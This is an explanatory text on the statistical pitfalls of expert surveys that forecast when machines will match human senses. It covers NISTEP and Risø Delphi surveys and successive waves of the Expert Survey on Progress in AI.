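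MIT IDE's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* includes a question about when conversation between people and machines would be routine in customer service and retail. It reports a mean of 2025, a median of 2023, a standard deviation of 5 years and a "95% CI" from 2014 to 2035. Such conversation involves hearing if customers speak, but it also depends on language and on what companies decide to buy.

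If all 140 people gave a year, the standard error is 5 ÷ √140, or about 0.4 years, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs roughly from 2024 to 2026. MIT IDE's interval is more than ten times as wide. Apart from rounding, it equals the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, as do the intervals for other questions. For self-driving vehicles covering half of highway miles, the mean is 2032, the standard deviation is 7 years and the interval is 2018 to 2046. The intervals therefore seem to describe how much the answers varied, although "95% CI" normally refers to the precision of the mean. A reader who takes the label literally will greatly underestimate how precisely the survey measured the group's average, which was to within about a year.

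The interval also describes the answers poorly, because it begins three years before the survey. The rule that 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean holds for a bell curve, but these answers were lopsided because nobody could sensibly name a past year, while some people named years far in the future. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* lists published medical results for which the rule also gives impossible values, including an insulin concentration between −48 and 640. Quartiles would have described the answers to the MIT survey better, because they always lie within the range of years people named.

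Respondents could also answer "Later/Never", which gives no year to average. Seventeen people chose this option for the question of when a robot could beat a ranked human at tennis, which takes quick eyesight as well as quick movement. The published mean of 2030 presumably covers only the others, so it makes the group look more optimistic than it was. In the most extreme case, which is unrelated to the senses, 71 people answered "Later/Never" to the question of when AI would raise US workers' median income by 15%. If all 140 answered, that is more than half, so the true median is "Later/Never", not the published 2030.

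MIT IDE reported the most consensus on translation, conversation and reading medical images, which had the smallest standard deviations. People also expected these events soonest, and guesses about the near future have less room to differ. Relative to the average expected wait, people disagreed more about conversation than about machines performing most surgery, which MIT IDE listed among the largest disagreements. The standard deviation for conversation was 5 years on an average wait of 8 years, or about 60%. For surgery, it was 8 years on an average wait of 19 years, or about 40%.

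Lopsided answers also pull the mean away from the median. The gap for conversation was only two years in the MIT survey, but it becomes huge when a survey counts "never" as an enormous number of years. Excluding such answers only partly closes the gap. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which left out answers above 5,000 years, the median wait for a 50% chance of AI doing 90% of paid tasks was 25 years and the mean was 65. One unusual expert in a group of ten can move the mean by at most 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but by any amount when answers are given in years. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* concludes that averaging single-number forecasts works badly when they include extreme values, and that adding experts makes the result worse. It found that adding experts does help when forecasts are given as probabilities.

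### Measures of agreement

Some studies summarise agreement across all their questions in a single number. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

> α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is how much the ratings of the same item differ from each other. The expected disagreement is how much they would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

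For the four invented questions together, using squared differences between ratings, alpha is only 0.03. It is low partly because the experts disagree about smell, and partly because the four means are close together, so shuffling the ratings among the questions would change little. If all four questions had received the same ratings as colour discrimination, with eight experts out of ten answering 3 each time, alpha would be −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Alpha measures whether experts can tell the items apart, so it can be close to zero even when nearly everyone agrees that machines are halfway there on every sense.

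Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 52 AI experts to rate on five-point scales how far AI could automate work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement, so the experts agreed much better than chance but far from perfectly. The study covered only tasks that people can do on a computer and excluded robots, so agreement about touch or smell could be quite different.

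The procedure also favoured agreement. At least two experts rated each task, and the team added reviews to keep the standard deviation at or below 1. By the formula above, two ratings two points apart have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a pair of experts could differ by at most one point. Such a rule catches careless ratings, but it can also hide a real dispute.

Leaving out disputed items has a similar effect. Shao and colleagues also asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to take over their tasks. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, they found that differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the remaining variation in answers. As a check, they kept only 238 of the 844 tasks, chosen partly because workers' ratings of them varied little, and that share rose to about 40%. Comparisons of agreement between two surveys therefore need to account for whether either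 survey dropped or reviewed the items on which people disagreed.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

The measures so far show how experts differ from each other, but not how sure each expert is. Ten experts who all answer 3 for colour discrimination may be certain, or they may all be guessing.

A survey has to collect more than a single rating from each expert to show both how much the experts disagree and how unsure each one is. In one invented case, expert A is certain that depth perception will be at level 2 in 2030, and expert B is certain that it will be at level 4. In another, both experts give even chances to levels 2 and 4. Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives 50% for each level in both cases, even though the experts disagree in the first case and are equally unsure in the second.

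A rule called the law of total variance separates the two. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, here calculated by weighting each squared distance by its probability.)

> total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The total variance is 1 for both the certain experts (0 + 1) and the unsure ones (1 + 0). Most real cases lie in between. If A gives even chances to levels 2 and 3, and B to levels 4 and 5, each has a variance of 0.25 and their means are 2.5 and 4.5. The variance between those means is 1, so the total is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, of which 80% is disagreement.

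Murphy and colleagues applied this rule to forecasts for which experts gave a median and two quartiles. Across all such questions, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. These shares depend on assumptions about how likely each expert considers extreme outcomes, because calculating them requires fitting a curve to the expert's three numbers.

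The panel's question most closely related to the senses was what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles will provide in 2030. The answer depends on machine vision, but also on prices and permits. The experts' median forecast was 20%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 10% to 40%. An individual expert's own quartiles were typically 8% and 35%, so the average expert was about as unsure as the group was divided. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the total spread in the experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts for 47%. Among members of the public who answered the same question, uncertainty accounted for 34% and disagreement for 66%.

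An organiser's next step should depend on whether the experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. If they are each confident but disagree, a discussion may reveal that they read the question differently or know different facts. If they are all unsure, discussion is unlikely to help much, and money may be better spent on testing machines. Recruiting more experts reduces the standard error, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce uncertainty or disagreement.

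Disagreement among experts is also a poor substitute for a measure of their uncertainty. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) studied economists' forecasts for the euro area and found that uncertainty depended strongly on who the forecaster was, while disagreement depended strongly on when the forecasters answered. Experts on machine senses may differ from economists, but finding out requires a survey that measures both.

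When experts forecast dates, the gap between an expert's 10% and 90% dates can measure their uncertainty, as in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. For ratings, each expert can divide 100% among the five answers. An expert on smell might put 40% on level 1, 30% on level 2 and 10% on each of the others. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement* (Krüger, 2024) shows that the split into uncertainty and disagreement also works for other measures of spread, including those for forecasts about separate categories such as these. Each expert has to give five numbers per question instead of one, so a survey that used this method for all the senses would have to ask little else.

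## Delphi surveys of sensing technology

Experts in a Delphi survey can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The aim is to reduce disagreement between them as well as measure it. Governments use these surveys to plan research decades ahead, and they ask about sensors among other technologies.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and a philosopher on its staff named it after the Greek oracle. NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI's *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (1994) traces the method to a 1948 experiment in predicting the winners of horse races. No record survives of the predictions' accuracy.

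Japan has the longest series of these surveys, about one every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run them since the fifth, in 1992. They cover all of science and technology, so sensing is only a small part of each.

### How the rounds work

The organisers first need statements about future technology, which NISTEP calls topics. According to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), 135 experts in twelve panels wrote 832 topics. Panels also consult earlier surveys. For the 11th survey, NISTEP gave them the ten most closely related topics from the 10th for each subfield. This is one reason topics recur, often with changed wording.

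In the first round, respondents rate each topic's importance and say when they expect it to happen. The ninth survey asked when the technology would exist somewhere in the world and when people in Japan would be using it. For an artificial nose, the first date could be when a prototype works and the second when food shops can buy one. Respondents chose a period, such as 2016–2020 or 2021–2030, or answered "will not be realised" or "don't know". A published median of 2023 is therefore an estimate of where the middle answer falls within 2021–2030.

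The organisers then return the questionnaire with a summary of the first round. NISTEP's reports show the answers to each topic as a small pentagon on a timeline. Its left edge marks the first quartile, its peak the median and its right edge the third quartile. Respondents can change or keep their answers, and the second round's median becomes the official forecast.

In an invented example, eight experts forecast when Japanese shops will use a handheld device that judges the freshness of fish by smell as reliably as a typical shopper does.

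| Round | Invented answers | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2039, 2045, 2060 | 2034 | 2030 to 2042 |
| Second | 2028, 2031, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2039, 2060 | 2034 | 2031 to 2038 |

Three experts moved their answers closer to the middle after seeing the summary. The interquartile range fell from 12 years to 7, but the median stayed the same. The expert who answered 2060 kept that answer, perhaps because they build gas sensors and know how quickly the sensors wear out. The pentagon chart doesn't show the experts' reasons.

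About 2,900 people answered the ninth survey, in November 2009 and February 2010. Nearly half worked at universities and two thirds were 50 or older. For the 11th survey, the organisers invited more than 100,000 researchers through a national database, and others through learned societies and business associations, according to NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* (2019). They received 5,352 responses, so at most about 5% of those invited answered.

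### Sensing topics in the Japanese surveys

NISTEP keeps a searchable database of roughly 10,000 topics from all twelve surveys. Two of its researchers, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched it for topics that mention AI and found 122. There were 13 in the 1987 survey, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025, and they connect these changes with successive booms in AI. One of the 2010 survey's panels dealt with information technology, so the zero does not mean that experts expected nothing from intelligent machines. The count leaves out any topic on machine vision that doesn't use the term "AI".

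Several of the 122 topics involve seeing, hearing or tasting. The table lists these topics in shortened form, with the importance scores from each survey in which they appeared. Kishimoto and Tomizawa single out scores of 80 or more as high.

| Topic | Importance score |
|---|---|
| A chip that understands emotions | 64 (1997), 59 (2001), 49 (2005) |
| AI that understands what people say and joins the conversation | 72 (2015) |
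| AI that can referee sports | 54 (2015) |
| A diagnostic device that quickly identifies diseased tissue | 86 (2019) |
| Measuring how good food tastes and storing the results in a database | 65 (2019), 78 (2025) |
| Watching for signs of disaster that human eyes miss | 77 (2019), 84 (2025) |

These scores measure how important the respondents thought each topic was. Kishimoto and Tomizawa do not list the forecast dates. An expert could give a topic a high score because it is nearly ready or because it is difficult and deserves more money, so the scores do not measure how soon a machine will be able to follow a conversation.

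Even with dates, most of these topics would be poor evidence about human-level senses. A laboratory could measure how good food tastes by comparing people's ratings with the food's chemistry, without building a machine that tastes anything. A chip might recognise emotions from a face, a voice or a written message. The disaster topic mentions human eyes, but the machine only has to notice something that people overlook. A satellite that measures ground movement could do that without recognising any objects.

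None of the 122 short descriptions mentions touch or smell. The search term may be part of the reason, because engineers who develop tactile sensors do not always call their work AI.

The latest survey, the 12th, covers 836 topics in eight fields and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024. The organisers planned a second round for August and September, open only to people who had answered the first, and added the results to the database in 2025. The survey's two topics in the table, on taste and disasters, both scored higher than in 2019, but Kishimoto and Tomizawa found that importance scores for AI topics have generally tended to rise.

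### Judging whether old topics came true

Since the fifth survey, Japanese experts have also judged whether topics from earlier surveys came true. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how the twelve panels that wrote the new topics for the ninth survey also rated each topic from the first five surveys as "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized".

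A topic counts as partly realised if some of what it describes has happened, or if it has come true from some points of view but not all. Suppose an old topic predicted a device that measures colour, smell, sound and touch as people perceive them. If a device could do this only for colour and sound, a panel would probably call the topic partly realised. It would then count as much towards the overall share as a topic that had come true in every detail.

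Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part. Cuhls (2016) gives a separate share for each of the first four surveys in *Shaping the Future*. The table combines these shares with Yokoo's figures on the size of each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Respondents | Fully or partly realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 69% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 68% |
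| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 73% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 66% |

The similar shares do not show that forecasting was equally good each time. A topic from 1971 had 16 more years to come true than one from 1987. A panel could also raise its share by writing less ambitious topics.

A topic could count as realised even if it came true 20 years late. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. The 70% realisation rate therefore doesn't show that the surveys' dates are accurate. Respondents to the 11th survey expected about 90% of its topics to be in use by 2035, which looks optimistic if around 30% of earlier topics had still not come true after decades.

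One of Yokoo's examples of unrealised topics is close to smell. In 1992, experts forecast that by 2004 people would be using an instrument that detects substances at one part per trillion. The panel judged the forecast unrealised and gave low demand as the reason. This is surprising, since laboratories in 2009 could already measure some metals in water at that level. The panel may have expected the instrument to work for many more substances, but the topic's wording doesn't require this. A different panel could reasonably have called the topic partly realised.

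Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, but in the fourth and fifth surveys, panels attributed about 30% of the failures to alternative technologies. This is a particular risk for topics about sensors. For example, a topic that predicts robots will navigate by sonar fails if they all navigate by camera instead.

Cuhls objects to counting realised topics because the surveys are meant to influence what happens. If a forecast leads a government to stop supporting a technology, the topic fails, but the survey has served its purpose. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Cuhls gives the example of the fax machine, which Japanese ministries encouraged companies to bet on in 1972 after the first survey. This is a good argument against using the 70% to decide whether the surveys were worth the money. It doesn't help someone who wants to know when machines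 will match the human sense of smell, because the forecast date is still wrong even if a government's response to the forecast made it wrong.

### The Risø sensor survey

Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the Danish Sensor Technology Center ran a survey entirely about sensors in 2001. Andersen, Jørgensen and Rasmussen (2001), in *Sensor Technology Foresight*, explain that they collected topics from four expert workshops and from earlier studies, including Japan's sixth survey. They and the workshop participants turned these into about 125 statements. Each was supposed to name a type of sensor, its underlying technology, its application and one of four stages:

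- "Elucidation" means that scientists have worked out the principle.
- "Development" means that engineers have reached a specific technical goal or finished a prototype.
- "Practical use" means the first useful product or service.
- "Widespread use" means that the product or service is common.

Naming the stage settles whether a prototype counts.

Experts at the last workshop rated every statement for market impact and technical uncertainty. The organisers used these ratings to choose 46 statements for the questionnaire, but they also reserved places for each type of sensor and considered what mattered to Danish developers. They invited 1,194 people by e-mail but could not reach 130 of them, and 174 responded. *Sensor foresight* (Andersen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2004) reports respondents from 24 countries, although 38% were Danish and 90% European.

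The organisers called this an adapted Delphi survey because the workshops came first. The questionnaire had only one round, so it did not meet the usual definition of a Delphi survey, in which respondents see the group's answers and can revise their own.

Four of the statements concern human senses or something close to them. Respondents rated each statement's technical feasibility and market volume as high, medium or low. The organisers scored these answers as 100, 0 and −100 and averaged them to get an index. If 30% answer "high", 32% "medium" and 38% "low", the index is −8.

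| Statement, shortened | Feasibility | Market volume |
|---|---|---|
| Development of image recognition sensors fast enough to respond to athletes' movements | 37 | −7 |
| Widespread use of artificial noses | 24 | 16 |
| Practical use of sensors that replace human sensation by stimulating nerves directly | −6 | 3 |
| Practical use of sensors that give fully reproducible measurements of human perception, such as colour, smell, sound and touch | −8 | 37 |

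Respondents were fairly hopeful about artificial noses, but the statement sets no threshold for how good the noses have to be.

The statement about human perception, by contrast, demands too much. It combines four senses, although instruments that measure colour roughly as an average eye sees it were already common in 2001. It also requires "fully reproducible" measurements, but people disagree about smells and even change their own minds about them. Of the respondents whose answers counted, 16% said this would never happen. Some may have doubted the sensors, and others that there was anything consistent to measure.

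Across all 46 statements, 37% of the answers put the date between 2001 and 2005, 39% put it between 2006 and 2010, and 4% were "never". Andersen and colleagues call these shares of topics, but they must be shares of answers, because no statement received more than 28% "never". The report gives individual dates mainly for the ten highest-ranked statements. One of these was the widespread use of biosensors, which use biological material to detect chemicals; 30% expected this in 2001–2005, 36% in 2006–2010 and 30% in 2011–2015. This even spread suggests that respondents had different products in mind, since "biosensors" could mean a glucose meter or an implant that warns of cancer.

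The survey's best feature is how it handles expertise. For every statement, respondents said whether they were expert in, knowledgeable about or unfamiliar with the subject, and the organisers ignored the other answers of anyone who was unfamiliar. This keeps out guesses but shrinks the sample. On the statement about stimulating nerves, 122 of the 174 respondents said they were unfamiliar, which leaves at most 52 whose answers counted.

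Respondents judged their own expertise, and NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI warn that specialists tend to be optimistic about developments they are involved in. They recommend also asking well-informed outsiders. The statement with the most self-declared experts, 42, was about microelectromechanical systems (tiny devices such as the motion sensors in phones), and it ranked first in both feasibility and market volume. That may be because the technology really was promising, but workshop participants had already complained that its name was a buzzword. Publishing the experts' answers separately from those of respondents who were only knowledgeable would have shown whether the experts were more optimistic.

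### Does feedback add knowledge?

The main criticism of Delphi surveys is that experts change their answers to fit in, not because they have learned something. NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI summarise the psychological research supporting this criticism. People who are unsure look for an anchor, such as the group's average. Many people also find it uncomfortable to disagree with their colleagues, and the more it bothers them, the more pressure they feel to change their answers. Some of the researchers they cite conclude that group pressure decisively influences the consensus, in addition to any information the experts receive.

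Defenders reply that the pressure would be worse in a meeting. In a questionnaire, nobody has to contradict a famous professor in public, and experts can change their minds without losing face or keep their original answers. NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI add that expert judgement has few alternatives for forecasts of 20 to 30 years, and that methods in which groups interact have done better than asking knowledgeable individuals. But that comparison doesn't show that feedback helps, because averaging several independent answers also tends to beat asking one person. NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI also accept that Delphi surveys are no more exact than other ways of forming a group opinion.

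German experts answered the Japanese questions in a survey of their own, and the two groups broadly agreed about the prospects for most technologies, although they differed on individual topics. This gives the defence some support, because feedback within one group can't easily explain agreement between two. But experts in both countries read much of the same research and may share its mistakes.

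The most direct evidence on how feedback affects answers comes from Japan's tenth survey. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the answers before and after feedback. The median date changed for about 20% of topics, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics.

The critics would predict this narrowing, but it could also happen if the experts had learned something. The later dates are harder to explain by conformity, because the median doesn't change when an expert moves towards it without passing it, as in the fish example. Some respondents may have thought of obstacles they had missed in the first round. But people also drop out between rounds, and if the optimists are more likely to leave, the median moves later without anyone changing their mind.

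For the other 80% of topics, the forecast date did not change in the second round. Where the range narrowed, the forecast looked more certain to readers, which was misleading if the experts had no new evidence.

A Delphi survey can hide a good answer even without feedback. In the sixth survey, experts forecast that scientists would clone livestock from body cells by 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, a Scottish team announced that it had cloned Dolly the sheep. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of the median, which can conceal a minority who foresee a breakthrough. The same could happen with touch, with or without a second round, if only a few respondents have seen a new sensor.

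NISTEP seems to have recognised the drawback of consensus. It based the main analysis of its tenth survey on the answers from before the feedback, because it wanted to explore a wide range of possibilities. Yokoo and Koshiba still recommend repeated rounds for emerging technologies and other uncertain topics. This is questionable, because experts who are unsure are the most likely to anchor on the group's answer. For example, most respondents know little about machine smell and touch, so the few specialists who read a summary of the first round would mainly learn what the others had guessed.

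To show that feedback adds knowledge, researchers would have to check whether second-round dates are closer to the truth than first-round dates. Japan has decades of forecasts that could be used for this, but its panels judged only whether topics came true, not when. An organiser could also ask all respondents twice and show the summary to a random half. If both halves moved to later dates, the shift would probably be due to second thoughts rather than feedback. If only the half that saw the summary moved closer together, the feedback would have caused the change. Comparing both halves' dates with what happened later would show whether the feedback had helped.

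## Comparing answers from different years

Suppose one survey gives 2040 as the year when machines will locate sounds as well as people do, and a later survey gives 2035. Experts may have become more optimistic, but the second survey may also have reached different people, or its organisers may have changed the question.

### Three kinds of comparison

Suppose that in 2026 an organiser asks 40 hearing researchers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well machines will locate sounds in 2030 and in 2035. The average rating is 3 for 2030 and 4 for 2035. The same researchers rated both years in one sitting, so the rise reflects the progress they expect between those years, not a change in their opinions.

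In 2028, the organiser asks 40 other researchers about 2035, and their average is 4.3. Machines may have improved faster than researchers had expected, or the second 40 may have been more optimistic to begin with. If the organiser asks the original 40 again instead, they form a panel, and new respondents can't explain a change in their answers.

| Possible cause of a difference | One group, several dates | New people each time | Same people again |
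|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in machines | Only expected progress | Yes | Yes |
| Different respondents | No | Yes | Only if some drop out |
| Altered wording | Only if the wording varies between dates | Yes | Yes |
| A new idea of "human level" | Unlikely in one sitting | Yes | Yes |
| Chance | Yes, but less | Yes | Yes, but less |

A change in what respondents mean by "human level" is the hardest of these causes to notice. A researcher may have thought in 2016 that human-level hearing meant taking dictation, then decided, once phones could do that, that it meant following one voice in a crowd. That researcher could give the same forecast of ten years in a later survey even though machines had improved a great deal.

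Chance matters less in a panel because each person serves as their own comparison. The standard error of the difference between two averages is:

> standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. Two separate samples have an r of 0, so if each average has a standard error of 2 years, the difference has a standard error of √(4 + 4) = 2.8 years, and chance could easily produce a 4-year shift. In a panel where r is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is √(4 + 4 − 4.8) = 1.8 years, and a 4-year shift is more than twice that.

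### Why "ten years away" is not a date

A researcher who said in 2016 that a task was ten years away was predicting 2026, while one who said the same in 2023 was predicting 2033, seven years later. To give the same date as the 2016 prediction, a researcher in 2023 would have had to answer "three years".

> change in the date = years between the surveys + change in the wait

Both question formats in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI have this problem, because they count years from the date of the survey. In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2061. In the 2022 survey, it was 2060. The wait shrank by about seven years, but six of those came from the time between the surveys rather than from growing optimism.

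An organiser can avoid the problem by asking about the same calendar year, such as 2040, in every wave. Experts in later waves then look ahead over a shorter period, but they are still judging the same event.

### New and returning respondents in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that compared new and returning respondents with the 2016 wave. The researchers wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 responded. Many skipped the forecasting questions, so the analysis included only 296. The researchers also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 responded, and the researchers could match 49 people's answers with their earlier ones.

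| Group | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New respondents each time | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 people who answered twice | 2062 | 2076 |

Each date is the year by which the group gave human-level or high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving. These forecasts are for AI in general, but a survey about a single sense could use the same design and would have the same problems.

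The 2016 and 2019 surveys used different definitions, which matters because the new respondents' dates look stable. The 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition shown to new respondents in 2019 required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks listed in O\*NET better than the median person paid to do them. The 2019 target is easier, so respondents should expect machines to reach it sooner. If their dates are no earlier, either researchers had become more pessimistic and the easier target hid the change, or they paid little attention to the definition.

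The 49 returning respondents saw the 2016 definition again, and their date was 14 years later than before. This is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change when they analysed all 49 together. When they split the group by question format, the shift was significant among those who gave the chance of success within a set number of years (p = 0.03) but not among those who gave a number of years (p = 0.86). Each half contained only about two dozen people. If nobody had changed their mind, at least one of two such tests would still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time.

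The 49 returning respondents were only 14% of the original group. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to return, and they tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so the other 303 might not have changed their answers in the same way. Uneven return rates can't explain the change among the 49, because the comparison uses the same people in both years.

The method of analysis can also shift a date. Grace and colleagues get 2061 from the 2016 answers by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues get 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define people's curves and drawing one curve from those medians. This three-year difference is larger than the two-year difference between the dates forecast by the 2016 and 2019 samples.

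### Changed questions about single tasks in 2019

The 2019 survey also repeated 18 of the 2016 tasks, including transcribing speech and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it. The descriptions of those two tasks were almost unchanged, but the event that respondents had to forecast changed from the task being "feasible" for a leading laboratory to somebody having achieved it and made it public.

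Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison one-sided. Publication can't come before feasibility, so a later date in 2019 may only reflect the stricter standard, while an earlier date must mean researchers' beliefs have changed. For 13 of the 18 tasks, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample.

The argument about the standard is sound, but "must" is too strong. The 2019 respondents were different people, and each task received only about 37 forecasts on average. The survey also shortened the horizons in its fixed-years format from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, which may have led people to think of nearer dates.

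Small changes to a task also matter. Respondents in 2019 seemed more optimistic about robots assembling LEGO sets, a task that needs sight and probably touch. But the 2019 description allowed specialised robot hardware, which makes the task much easier, while the Expert Survey on Progress in AI requires non-specialised hardware.

Statistical tests were inconclusive on whether the task forecasts as a whole had changed. Among the tasks that depend on sight, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects showed a significant difference in one test but not in another. The panel of returning respondents gave fewer than ten pairs of answers for each task, too few to test the tasks separately. Across all tasks, those who answered in years gave longer waits in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.041), the opposite of what the new samples suggest. The stricter standard could explain the longer waits.

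### The general forecast in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues give these dates for AI in general from the first three waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI:

| Forecast | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

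The even-chance date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the difference was highly significant among respondents who answered in years. Mixing question formats doesn't explain it either, because in 2023 even the format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

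New respondents are a more serious possibility, because the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. However, Grace and colleagues compared people from the two original conferences with the rest and found similar opinions. Where respondents studied could also matter, since those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks 11 years sooner than others did. They made up about 39% of the 2023 respondents in that comparison. Even if none of the 2022 respondents had studied in Asia, that difference could account for only about 4 of the 13 years.

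The best remaining explanation is a change of opinion, and the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious possible cause. The survey can't confirm this, or separate the effect of what researchers learned about the technology from that of the public excitement around it. Many of the 2023 respondents had also taken an earlier wave, but the published comparison treats the waves as separate samples.

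The dates for all occupations are much less steady. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. Only 97 people answered this question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and some gave dates centuries away. Much of the first movement is probably chance, since it's hard to see why researchers would have become so much more pessimistic during six years of rapid progress.

The table also shows why one date per wave is not enough. Compared with the 2016 respondents, those in 2023 gave an earlier date for a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks but a later date for a 10% chance, so they thought this was more likely by the middle of the century but less likely in the next few years.

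Corrections to the analysis can also change a forecast date. Grace and colleagues note in their preprint that they first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, and that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. That one-year change is small compared with the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but it is as large as the whole difference between the 2016 and 2022 waves.

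### Single tasks in 2022 and 2023

For single tasks, the change was much smaller. Of the 32 tasks in both waves, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The count alone is weak evidence, since 32 coin tosses give 21 or more heads about one time in 18. The average is more convincing because it is well over twice its standard error. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years, though the usual formula gives 0.35 for 32 tasks with their standard deviation of 2.0. Both standard errors treat the tasks as independent, which isn't quite true because each respondent judged four of them.

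The shifts of one year and 13 years also conflict less than they appear to. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so the dates for those tasks could not move much earlier.

Grace and colleagues report, however, that dates were later in the new waves than in 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks, and earlier for only three. The preprint lists all 32 tasks as part of the 2016 survey, so it is unclear where the journal article's figure of 18 comes from. Researchers seem to have kept estimating similar waits as the years passed, which moved the predicted dates later.

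Some of these later dates may come from tasks that machines could already do. The organisers kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. The lowest sensible answer is "0 years", so if everyone thinks a task is already feasible and gives that answer in every wave, its date moves from 2016 to 2022 to 2023, as if experts were growing more pessimistic. This problem is especially likely to affect questions about perception, because machines learned to do many such tasks early.

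### Seeing and hearing tasks

Grace and colleagues also tested each task separately, using only the answers given in years. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after leaving out the most extreme answers. The table shows the results for tasks that depend on sight or hearing. Respondents gave these answers as the number of years they expected to wait, so the published differences appear to be changes in the wait. The last column allows for the 1.3 years between the two waves.

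| Task | Fall in the wait, in years | Confidence interval | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hearing** | | | |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Provide phone banking | 1.2 | −0.7 to 3.1 | 0.1 years later |
| **Sight** | | | |
| Build a 3D model from a short video | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 | 0.6 years earlier |
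| Recognise an object seen once | 1.2 | −2.3 to 4.7 | 0.1 years later |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.3 | 1.1 years later |
| Beat top StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | −0.5 | −1.8 to 0.9 | 1.8 years later |

The intervals for transcription, speech translation and 3D models lie entirely above zero, so the waits for these tasks almost certainly became shorter. But a researcher who predicted the same date in both surveys would have given a wait 1.3 years shorter in 2023. A fall in the wait therefore counts as a change of opinion only if it differs from 1.3 years, and for six of the seven tasks the interval includes 1.3.

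The exception is StarCraft, where the date moved later, but this may be chance as well. If opinions about all seven tasks had stayed the same, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one interval excluding 1.3. Even if the result were certain, it would be poor evidence about machine vision, because StarCraft depends as much on strategy as on sight.

The answers are therefore at most weak evidence that researchers moved the dates for understanding speech earlier. The forecast for AI as a whole moved by 13 years in the same period, but the answers show no sign of a general shift for sight, so applying the 13 years to machine vision would be badly wrong.

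Adding venues probably didn't hide a larger change. In 2023, answers for transcription differed by only two weeks between respondents from the original two conferences and those from the added venues. The difference was less than half a year for the other tasks in the table except phone banking. For phone banking it was 1.3 years, about as large as the fall in the predicted wait, so the change in respondents might explain that fall.

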